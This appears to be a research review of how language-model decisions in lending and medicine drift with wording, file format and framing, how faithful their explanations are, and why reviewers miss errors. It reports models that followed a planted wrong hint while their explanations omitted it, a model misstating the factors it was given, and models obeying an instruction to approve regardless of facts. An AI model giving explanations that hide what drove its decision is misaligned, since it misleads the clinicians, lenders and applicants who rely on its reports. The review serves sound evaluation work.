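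The answer changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.41% of cases, but it went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse in only 0.63% (42 of 6,644). All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 cases the answer went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and in 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". So the loss version mostly made the models more cautious. The effect on the models' risk ratings was about five times as large when the chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%.

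Which figure is more useful, 32% or 0.63%, depends on what happens after a model answers "uncertain". If a lender sends uncertain cases to an underwriter and automatically refuses those marked "no", an applicant whose result changes from "uncertain" to "no" loses a human review. If a person reads every case anyway, the change matters less, though it could still influence that person. Three raters who didn't know which wording a model had received judged that its replies to loss versions presented more risk and gave more direct guidance.

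To measure chance, the researchers reworded 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and had three of the models answer each version three times. Repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7.12% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.32% of the time. Both figures compare pairs of answers, so the second would also be about 7% if the wording had no effect. Roughly 27 of the 34 points therefore come from the wording. When the researchers stated both probabilities in every version, the disagreement fell to about the level of chance.

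This test is small, and one of its three models, GPT-4o-mini, was by far the most sensitive of the seven in the main test. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two conversational versions disagreed only 14.1% of the time, and that model's repeat-run baseline may differ from the 7.12% average, so the effect of wording on it could be much smaller than 27 points.

Most of these scenarios also have no correct answer. Whether to put 40% of one's savings into a friend's company depends on the possible gain and loss and on how much risk one can bear, and the request includes neither. "Uncertain" is probably the best answer to many of these questions. It's still a fault if a model's answer depends on which half of the odds a person mentions, but we can learn little from that fault about decisions in which a rule determines the answer.

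### Emotional stories and fixed rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested models on decisions that rules did determine, and the models' answers barely changed. It used nine scenarios, three each about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applies to refinance a mortgage, and the rules require at least 680. One version adds a vivid story about hardship and danger, while another adds a neutral passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Neither changes the score, so the right decision in both is to refuse. Eight models answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

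Averaged over all the scenarios, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins also give the result as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

The value of *h* was 0.003. An *h* of 0.3 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 65%, and the researchers cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for the effect of framing on people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other experiments with other tasks.

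Like the average gaps in the complaint study, Cohen's *h* can hide individual changes that cancel out, so the flip rate is a better figure to compare with the framing results. Decisions flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), so this study did find much less drift than the framing benchmark. The flips were split almost evenly between more and less favourable decisions. Chun and Elkins attribute them to leftover randomness, which is plausible at a temperature of 0.7.

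When the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models made the correct new decision 82.2% of the time, so they weren't simply repeating one answer. Most of the failures were in two grade appeals that required judging whether a student's documents were good enough, where the success rates were 44.1% and 55.3%. Success rates were 97–100% in four of the loan and triage scenarios, where the models only had to compare two numbers.

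The effect remained negligible even when the researchers removed the instruction telling the models that personal stories were inadmissible. The models could still be manipulated in other ways, since seven of the eight followed a direct instruction to approve regardless of the facts. The researchers deliberately left relevant evidence, such as a recent job loss, out of the hardship stories, but stories in real applications may include it.

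### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Some reported drift comes from the way researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six general benchmarks, using 12 instruction templates. Many earlier studies scored answers with simple rules, such as searching for an exact phrase or checking which option letter the model assigned the highest probability. These rules can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording is unexpected.

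On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under such a scoring rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to about half a point, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to the templates had come from the scoring.

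This objection applies strongly to IBM's study, where character-by-character matching counts any rephrasing as drift. It applies much less to tests where the model must choose from a short list of decisions, as in the framing benchmark and the loan scenarios, because rewording the explanation doesn't change the recorded decision. Most of the clinical and credit results would therefore hold up under better scoring, though some rely on a second model to classify free-text advice.

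Answers can also vary while accuracy stays stable. Human annotators checked 300 of the questions and found that the answers under the 12 templates were all right or all wrong for only 73% of them. Hua and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models. For a patient, it matters more that on the other 27% at least one template led to a right answer and another to a wrong one. That figure, like many others in this field, depends partly on the number of templates.

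### More versions, more disagreement

Suppose a model usually refuses a certain loan but approves it in 10% of runs, with each run independent of the others. Two runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, or the reverse, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Four runs agree only if all four refuse (0.9⁴ = 65.61%) or all four approve (0.1⁴ = 0.01%), so they are not unanimous in about 34% of cases. For *n* runs and a minority answer with probability *q*, the chance of at least one disagreement is

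1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ.

With *q* still at 10%, twelve runs would disagree 72% of the time and 36 runs 98% of the time. The rate rises only because there are more runs, as the model is equally unsteady in every case.

The 41.33% average for file formats counts a case if any of four formats disagree, so it should be compared with four submissions of one unchanged file rather than two. When a decision has two options, four independent runs disagree 1.75 to 2 times as often as two runs do, whatever the mix of steady and unsteady cases. If two submissions of one file disagree in 7% of cases, four will disagree in about 12–14% by chance alone.

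Hua and colleagues' 27% would similarly fall to between 4.5% and 15% of the questions if two templates picked at random were compared instead of all 12. The exact figure depends on how the right and wrong answers were spread over the templates.

In real data, the rate often rises more slowly than the formula predicts because a small group of cases is much more unsteady than the rest. In the study of complaints to banks, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time. If every complaint had been equally unsteady, about half would have had mixed decisions across all 36 styles, but only 14.6% did.

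The number of runs can distort the baseline too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. The researchers concluded that this was within the noise because verdicts varied across repeated runs 8.3% of the time. But the 8.3% counts disputes on which three runs were not unanimous, while each edited version was run only once. With two possible verdicts, two runs disagree two thirds as often as three runs do, so a fairer baseline is about 5.5%. The small edits may therefore have had a slight effect. For GPT-4.1, they changed 7.3% of verdicts, well above even that model's uncorrected baseline of 3.9%.

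The table below compares only pairs of answers. Its rows on table formats come from the test by Zhang, Ye and Zha, and it uses the corrected baseline for the disputes.

| Test | Changed between versions | Changed on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording, three models | 34.32% | 7.12% |
| Table format, Qwen3.8-27B | 12–18% | 1.1% |
| Table format, GPT-6 Luna | about 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Personal disputes, small edits, four models | 7.5% | about 5.5% |
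| Personal disputes, new point of view, four models | 24.3% | about 5.5% |

On the same task, chance could explain about three quarters of the changes for GPT-6 Luna but less than a tenth of those for Qwen3.8-27B. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a repeat-run baseline from the same model.

### Why one test finds 3% and another 32%

The loan scenarios and the framing benchmark both compare two versions at a time, so the number of versions can't explain the difference between their results. The type of task probably explains much of it. A credit score of 672 is below the minimum of 680 whatever else the applicant writes, but no rule determines whether someone should invest in a friend's startup. The two studies also changed different parts of the request. Chun and Elkins added material that the rules made irrelevant, while Zhang, Cui and colleagues reworded the central fact.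 A fairer comparison would reword the central fact in a rule-bound case, for example by replacing "a score of 672" with "8 points below the minimum".

A lender with firm cut-offs can therefore expect less drift from emotional wording than one that asks a model for an overall assessment. But cut-offs offer no protection if the file reader loses the credit score.

A decision is also more fragile when the model's two best options are nearly tied, because, as with table formats, a rounding difference or a new phrase can then tip it. An applicant 8 points below the minimum score is close to approval, but the decision isn't close for a model that reliably compares the two numbers. The results from the disputes fit this explanation. Across all the edits, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, while verdicts against the other party changed only 8.9% of the time. Verdicts were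 also roughly twice as likely to flip after an edit if the model had given different answers in repeated runs of the same dispute. A test made up of difficult cases will therefore find more drift than a test of typical ones, even with the same model.

An "uncertain" option adds two boundaries that a small shift can cross, one next to "yes" and one next to "no". The loan scenarios allowed only approval or refusal. Even if the framing benchmark had offered only "yes" and "no", it would surely have found more than 0.63%, because the models would have had to choose in all the cases they called uncertain, and some of those choices would have differed between the two wordings.

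The choice of model also has a large effect. In the framing benchmark, the rate of changed answers ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini. Excluding GPT-4o-mini lowers the average to about 27%. Newer models weren't always steadier, since GPT-5 changed its answer more often (33.40%) than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29.17%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 never went from "yes" to "no" or back, but it changed its answer in 22.81% of cases.

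## Does the stated evidence show what drove the decision?

The facts cited in a language model's explanation are an unreliable guide to what determined its decision. In one experiment, models named the factor that best explained their choices only 61% of the time. In tests with medical exam questions, deleting a fact used in a model's explanation usually left the answer unchanged, although this can happen even when the explanation is accurate.

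Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what determined the decision. An explanation can be unfaithful even if it is persuasive and the decision is correct. The tests of file formats detected evidence drift by comparing citations. If citations don't reflect what drove the decision, this comparison can miss a real change in what drove it or indicate a change that didn't happen.

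### Cited facts, decisive facts and attributions

Suppose a model refuses Ana a loan, citing the fact that she started her job four months ago. To check whether the job mattered, a tester deletes it from the application and resubmits the rest. The model still refuses. The tester then restores the job and deletes a late payment instead, and the model approves the loan. Removing the late payment changes the decision, although the model never cited it.

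Data scientists often use a separate method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), to divide a model's estimate among the facts. Suppose the model estimates a 20% risk of default for an average applicant and 50% for Ana. SHAP might attribute 25 of the 30 extra points to the late payment, 8 to her debts and 2 to her new job, and subtract 5 for her good income. The contributions always add up to the estimate:

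f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ.

Here f(*x*) is the estimate for applicant *x*, φ₀ is the average estimate, and each other φ is the contribution of one of the *m* facts. To calculate the contribution of the late payment, the software starts with the details of typical applicants and replaces them with Ana's one at a time. It records how much the estimate changes when it replaces the late payment detail. That change depends on which details it has already replaced, so the software repeats the process in many orders and takes the average.

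Deletion and SHAP show how the model's output responds to altered inputs, but they don't reveal the computation inside the model. Some of the altered inputs are unusual, such as an application with no payment history, and the model may treat them differently from normal ones.

### When the stated reason and the inferred reason differ

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can name what drives their choices. Models from four families chose between two invented options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on every attribute, so each choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named one attribute as the most important.

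The researchers also inferred the most important attribute from the model's behaviour. They fitted a logistic regression to its choices on 400 problems, which gave each attribute a weight. The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new problems, so the models were following a pattern. But the attribute a model named matched the one with the most influence in the regression only 61.0% of the time. The models almost never picked an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label (0.3% of answers at most), so they weren't naming attributes at random.

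This example, with invented weights, shows how the researchers compared the two attributes. A lender can make only one more loan, and a model must choose between Ana and another applicant, Ben.

| Attribute | Ana | Ben | Weight | Push towards Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Low | Medium | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Job security | Low | Medium | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Income | High | Low | 0.5 | −1.0 |
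| Savings | Medium | Medium | 0.6 | 0 |

The total is +1.3, so the regression predicts that the model will choose Ben, mainly because of payment history. The model does choose Ben, but gives job security as the reason. Deleting job security for both applicants leaves the total positive (+0.5), so the model should still choose Ben. Deleting payment history instead lowers the total to −0.2, so the model should switch to Ana. The factor whose deletion changes the model's actual choice more often is the better explanation of that choice.

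Freedman and Toni made such deletions in 314 cases where the named and inferred attributes differed. Deleting the inferred attribute changed 59.2% of the choices, and deleting the named one changed 36.0%. When they rated the attribute "medium" for both options instead of deleting it, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

The named attribute may matter even less than the 36.0% suggests, because much of that figure could be noise. The models ran with some randomness, and two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the order of the attributes or options could also vary. Noise should affect both kinds of deletion, though, so it doesn't easily explain the 23-point gap between them. The comparison does favour the inferred attribute somewhat, because the researchers selected it for its large estimated effect on the choice.

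These were artificial choices with four tidy ratings. A real loan file contains far more facts, many of them related, so what drove the decision is harder to infer and probably harder to name.

### Explanations of credit decisions

Studies of lending have mostly compared models' explanations with SHAP contributions. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters estimate whether borrowers on LendingClub, a US lending platform, would repay. They calculated SHAP contributions for 250 loans, which took about 440 requests to the model per loan. They also asked each model whether a feature, such as the debt-to-income ratio, affects an application positively, negatively or not at all.

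According to all three models' explanations, a higher debt ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP results were broadly consistent with this, except that very high ratios seemed to raise Gemma 2's estimates of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues write in their abstract that the explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but in their results they write that the two often do align. They discuss only one other feature in detail, the loan's credit sub-grade, and there the explanations matched SHAP for every model. The milder conclusion therefore fits their results better.

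Their question was also very general. Correctly answering that debt makes default more likely shows some knowledge of lending, but it doesn't show that debt determined the model's estimate for a particular borrower.

In many banks, a conventional scoring model would make the decision and a language model would only explain it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this arrangement with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained two scoring models on LendingClub data with 24 features and calculated which features mattered most for each of 500 borrowers. When the researchers supplied the correct ranking, the language models copied it with only one wrong feature name in 3,000 answers.

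Without the ranking, the language models had to infer the four most important features from the borrower's details and predicted risk. On average, 6% to 23% of their choices were correct. Picking four of the 24 features at random would score about 17%, and three of the six combinations of language model and scoring model did worse. A language model that scores so far below chance must be repeatedly choosing features that sound important but had little influence on the score. Two worked examples raised the range to 18–52%, which is still too low for a letter meant to tell people why a lender refused them.

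Giving the language model the right attributions doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a scoring system from five models and calculated each applicant's main risk factors with SHAP and LIME. (LIME fits a simple formula to the system's answers on slightly altered applications.) They then gave the four largest factors, and the direction of each one's effect, to Microsoft's phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 used them to write a short explanation.

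In the audited case, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The system estimated a 94% risk of default, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor. Phi-2's explanation didn't mention the loan's size. It listed four factors as raising the risk, but according to the attributions, three of them (age, income and the purpose of the loan) lowered it. Phi-2 had not been given age as a factor. The explanation was fluent enough that a loan officer in a hurry might well have accepted it.

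As Pratama and Tseng acknowledge, this is one documented case from a very small model, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors occur. A larger model would probably make fewer, since the models in Geng's study copied rankings well, but copying a list is easier than writing prose about it.

The attributions were also unstable. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. Similar applicants received very different attributions. Income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which Pratama and Tseng count as a further sign of instability. This is weaker evidence, because a low income should raise the risk and a high income should lower it.

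The attributions are unstable, so it is uncertain what drove the 94% estimate. But phi-2's reversal of the loan's purpose is still an error, because its task was to put the supplied factors into words.

### Explanations of medical answers

Most medical studies of faithfulness use questions from the MedQA exam set, because a changed answer is easy to detect when there are only a few options. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 questions and write out their reasoning. The researchers then removed the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a rate below 2% on 486 medical questions.

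Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and they take this as a sign that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the removals spoiled a larger number of answers than they corrected.

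A different experiment in the same study is more convincing. The researchers added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models had answered 86–92% of the questions correctly without a hint, but with it they chose the hinted option 74–85% of the time. Because the researchers had added the hint themselves, they knew what had changed the answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never did.

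A doctor reading one of those explanations would have seen only medical reasons for the wrong answer. Something similar could happen if a referral letter suggests a wrong diagnosis, although a hint that claims to give the correct answer is much blunter than anything in a normal letter.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one by one. The answer changed after 23.3% of the deletions. The rate was 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. The researchers conclude from this that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

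A simpler explanation is that models are usually less certain when they are wrong, and an uncertain model may change its answer after any edit, or even without an edit. On the questions where MedGemma's answers varied most between repeated runs, deleting a concept changed the answer 90% of the time. Averaged over the six models, about 12% of repeated runs differed from the model's usual answer. If the deletion test ran with the same randomness, chance could account for about half of the 23.3%.

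Some of the cited concepts weren't facts in the question. In the published example, GPT-4o-mini listed DiGeorge syndrome, which was its own diagnosis of the newborn in the question. Bolla and colleagues count the syndrome as a cause of the answer because the answer changed when they removed it, but their summary of the case doesn't mention the syndrome, so it isn't clear what they removed.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a finer measure, which compares how much each fact affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. Higher scores mean more faithful explanations. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on medical questions, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27, but these scores come from one example question, so they are weak evidence about either model.

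All of these studies rely mainly or entirely on exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade such reasoning, lists faithfulness as the clearest gap and notes that Afolabi and colleagues' removal test covered only multiple-choice answers. A free-text triage note could be either more or less faithful.

### Do reasoning models give more faithful explanations?

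Encouraging but mixed evidence suggests that a model's explanations are closer to the real causes of its decisions when it writes out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. Freedman and Toni ran each of their model families with and without such reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named the inferred attribute more often on all three topics, by 5 to 20 percentage points. Ministral's rate fell by 7 to 21 points, but the regression also predicted its choices less well with reasoning, so the inferred attribute was itself less certain.

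In Bolla and colleagues' study, deletions changed the answer most often for the reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but still only about 33% of the time. The share was 25% for GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning model gave its usual answer as consistently as GPT-4o-mini did, so the difference between the two is probably not just noise.

Outside medicine, a model's answer can depend heavily on its written steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested this by altering a model's internal activity at the point where it had written a step, then checking whether the answer changed as predicted. For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed. The usual test, editing the written text, gave 88.2% on the same problems, overstating how many steps mattered. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of steps passed, falling to 30% on problems that needed six steps.

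The gap between 77% and the 10% in medicine is partly due to differences in the problems themselves. In a chain of deductions, each step depends on the one before it. A medical exam question often includes several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them may not change the answer.

### Several explanations can be true at once

An important objection to this whole line of research is that clues can be redundant. Suppose the model's rule is to refuse a loan to anyone who has either a late payment or a low credit grade, and Ana has both. Deleting either fact alone doesn't change the decision, so a tester who made only single deletions would conclude that neither mattered, but deleting both would get her the loan. SHAP would attribute half of the decision to each fact.

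If the model cites the late payment in one answer and the grade in another, both explanations can be true without any change in its rule. A change in the evidence it cites therefore doesn't prove that the cause of its decision changed. The low rates in the medical deletion tests don't prove that the explanations were invented either, because a model could have used every clue it cited without needing any particular one.

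Credit data contain a lot of this redundancy. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the loan grade already reflects whether the applicant has defaulted before. A recorded default had one of the largest weights in a simple logistic regression but ranked 16th of 17 inputs in their combined system, which got much the same information from the grade. An explanation based on the combined system's attributions would mention the grade and leave out the default. It would describe the model correctly but could still mislead the applicant about why they had a poor grade.

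Redundant features also make some of the low scores look worse than they are. Geng and colleagues' data list a borrower's highest and lowest credit scores as separate features, although the two are only four points apart in the published examples. In one example, both are among the four "correct" answers, so a language model that named the credit score once and then gave another reason would lose a mark for a sensible choice.

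This objection explains much of the disagreement between the named and inferred attributes, but not all of it. Freedman and Toni found that they differed in 42.0% of cases where the two strongest attributes had nearly equal influence, but also in 11.0% of cases where one attribute was clearly the strongest. Redundancy also can't explain the experiment with wrong hints, because the medical facts had previously led the models to a different answer.

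In the file-format study's silent violations, the cited facts changed but the decision didn't. Citations alone can't show whether the cause of the decision changed. To find out, a tester would need to delete the same facts, one at a time and together, from both versions of the file. If deleting the late payment reverses the decision in Markdown but not in JSON, and the difference exceeds the repeat-run baseline, then the format affects more than the wording of the model's explanation.

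A lender should care what drove a decision even when the stated reason is true. If a model would refuse an applicant either for a late payment or for being unmarried, it could cite only the late payment, a true and probably lawful reason. The applicant couldn't tell from the letter that they would have been refused even if they had paid on time.

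## Why do software checks and human reviewers miss it?

Most safeguards check one answer at a time, so they can't detect a fault that appears only when someone compares two. An average over many answers can also hide the fault, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Human reviewers catch some wrong answers, but in one experiment doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages a language model had drafted for them.

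### Form and averages

A schema check would pass both answers about the credit-card client. A programmer could add stricter rules, such as rejecting any answer that cites a fact missing from the record, but both answers would probably pass that check too because they cited real details from his record.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a fault if it gives the same readings whether or not the fault is present. This can happen because no available signal could reveal the fault, or because nobody has installed an existing check that would. Drift can go undetected for either reason. No program can tell from a single answer that another file format would have reversed it, but if the institution submits the case in both formats, a very simple program can compare the decisions. The paper also classes 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, but public incidents are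 not a random sample of failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how common silent faults are.

Accuracy is the usual measure of whether a tool works. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. But accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change. For example, a triage tool that decides whether each of 100 patients needs emergency care could be equally accurate with typed notes and with exported tables, yet reach different decisions for many of the patients.

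| Typed notes | Exported tables | Patients | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Yes |

The tool is right for 80 of the 100 patients in each version, yet 20 patients get different decisions. A hospital that compared only the two accuracy rates would conclude that the format made no difference.

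Accuracy limits how much decisions can drift between two versions of a model. If a case has one right answer, the two versions' decisions can differ only when at least one is wrong, so the share of decisions that differ can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. If both versions are 80% accurate, up to 40% of decisions could differ, compared with at most 2% if both are 99% accurate. Average accuracy is therefore strong evidence of consistency only when it is very high.

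In a real example, Zhang and colleagues found that a Claude Haiku 4.5 workflow answered 55.43% of MedQA exam questions correctly with Markdown files and 57.16% with JSON files, a gap of 1.73 points. But its decision differed between the two formats in 16.14% of cases. If every changed answer had gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, switching from Markdown to JSON would have corrected about 8.9% of the answers and made about 7.2% wrong. Some changes were probably between two wrong options, so the true shares may be lower.

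The 16.14% flip rate is slightly too high to fit the study's other results, because this workflow's flip rates for Markdown and JSON against plain text add up to only 15.25%. The researchers may have calculated the 16.14% differently from the other two rates. Either way, the flip rate is many times larger than the gap in accuracy.

A steady average can also hide changes over time. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

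### Confidence and the option not to answer

A tool's stated confidence might seem a better warning. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For any level of confidence *c*,

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c.

However, good calibration doesn't rule out drift, because calibration is measured over groups of answers. If the triage tool had stated 80% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated on both the notes and the tables, and 20 decisions would still have differed.

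Confidence can still help flag cases for closer review. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters that cleared a confidence threshold, compared with 87.0% of those that did not. The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that turned out to be unrelated to the true one. But the study left out patients with several unrelated complaints or an openly uncertain diagnosis, for whom a reliable warning would matter most.

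A confidence threshold would not have worked well for the credit-card client. The workflow rated the client high risk with 80% confidence when the file was in Markdown, and low risk with 95% confidence when it was in JSON. If the lender had sent every answer below 90% to an underwriter, the file format would have determined whether anyone checked the decision.

The confidence a model writes in its answer is different from the probabilities it assigns to the options. In the test of table formats, decisions flipped mainly where those probabilities were nearly tied, so a small gap between them is a useful warning of drift. A workflow that returns only text doesn't show this gap.

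Models should become less confident when important information is missing, but they hardly did in a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations cited by Sivanathan and colleagues. When researchers cut the patient's history to 20% complete, the rate at which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models didn't consider a wider range of diagnoses either. The paper gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache but doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask about this and recommends routine follow-up. With complete histories, models of the same kind reached the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Sivanathan and colleagues argue against autonomous triage and may have chosen the more worrying results, but the gap between these results is still hard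 to dismiss.

The permitted answers can hide uncertainty too. Suppose a model estimates a borrower's chance of default at 51% from one format and 49% from another. If the output field allows only "high risk" or "low risk", that two-point difference produces opposite decisions, and the log won't show that both were close. An option such as "refer to an underwriter" would help only if the model used it when it should. OpenEvidence abstained on some triage prompts, but only for mild illnesses, and the headache test suggests that models rarely abstain even when the missing detail could indicate an emergency.

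### Do doctors notice wrong advice?

A doctor who reviews a tool's answer normally sees only one version of it. A doctor who always knew the right decision and enforced it would correct any wrong version, so drift would disappear from every case that has a right decision. Drift would remain in borderline cases, where a careful doctor could accept either answer. Trials in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice don't test drift directly, but they show how far real reviewers are from always correcting wrong answers.

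Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

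Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

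The comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so part of that loss may reflect missing help rather than harm. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below a no-AI baseline. The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training don't make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

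Reviewers may do worse with routine messages than with diagnostic puzzles. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

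With that level of review, most of the drift in the triage example would remain. For each of the 20 patients with conflicting decisions, one of the two decisions is wrong. A reviewer who corrected a third of the wrong decisions and never changed a right one would leave about 13 of the 20 conflicts. Triage differs from message-writing, and a nurse may well look harder at an emergency case, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

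Experience helps, but an older type of test suggests it doesn't help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. These drops are much larger than those in the GPT-4o trial, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the suggestions covered a single rating, while the Pakistani physicians received marks for their whole line of reasoning.

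### Citations and explanations

Vendors often present citations as a way for doctors to check a model's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations helped doctors correct their own mistakes but also made wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers built a tool called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and uses a language model (Llama-4 Scout in this part of the study) to answer questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

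The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The results depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Good outcome | With a supporting citation | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Physician adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
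| Physician right, CORA wrong | Physician keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without supporting the claim, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when this happened.

Only 48 decisions tested whether physicians would resist wrong advice, so the percentages in the last row are imprecise. The study also didn't randomize citation quality. Physicians may have seen support in the citations because they already found the wrong answer plausible, in which case the citations weren't the only reason they accepted it. A fair test would show some physicians a wrong answer with a persuasive passage and others the same answer without it.

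The result still matters for evidence drift because a reviewer who sees one answer judges it partly by the facts it cites, and those facts can change with the format of the record. Each of the two lists about the credit-card client, for example, could have looked like adequate support for its conclusion. The cited facts also don't reliably show what produced the decision, so a reviewer who reads them carefully may still miss the problem.

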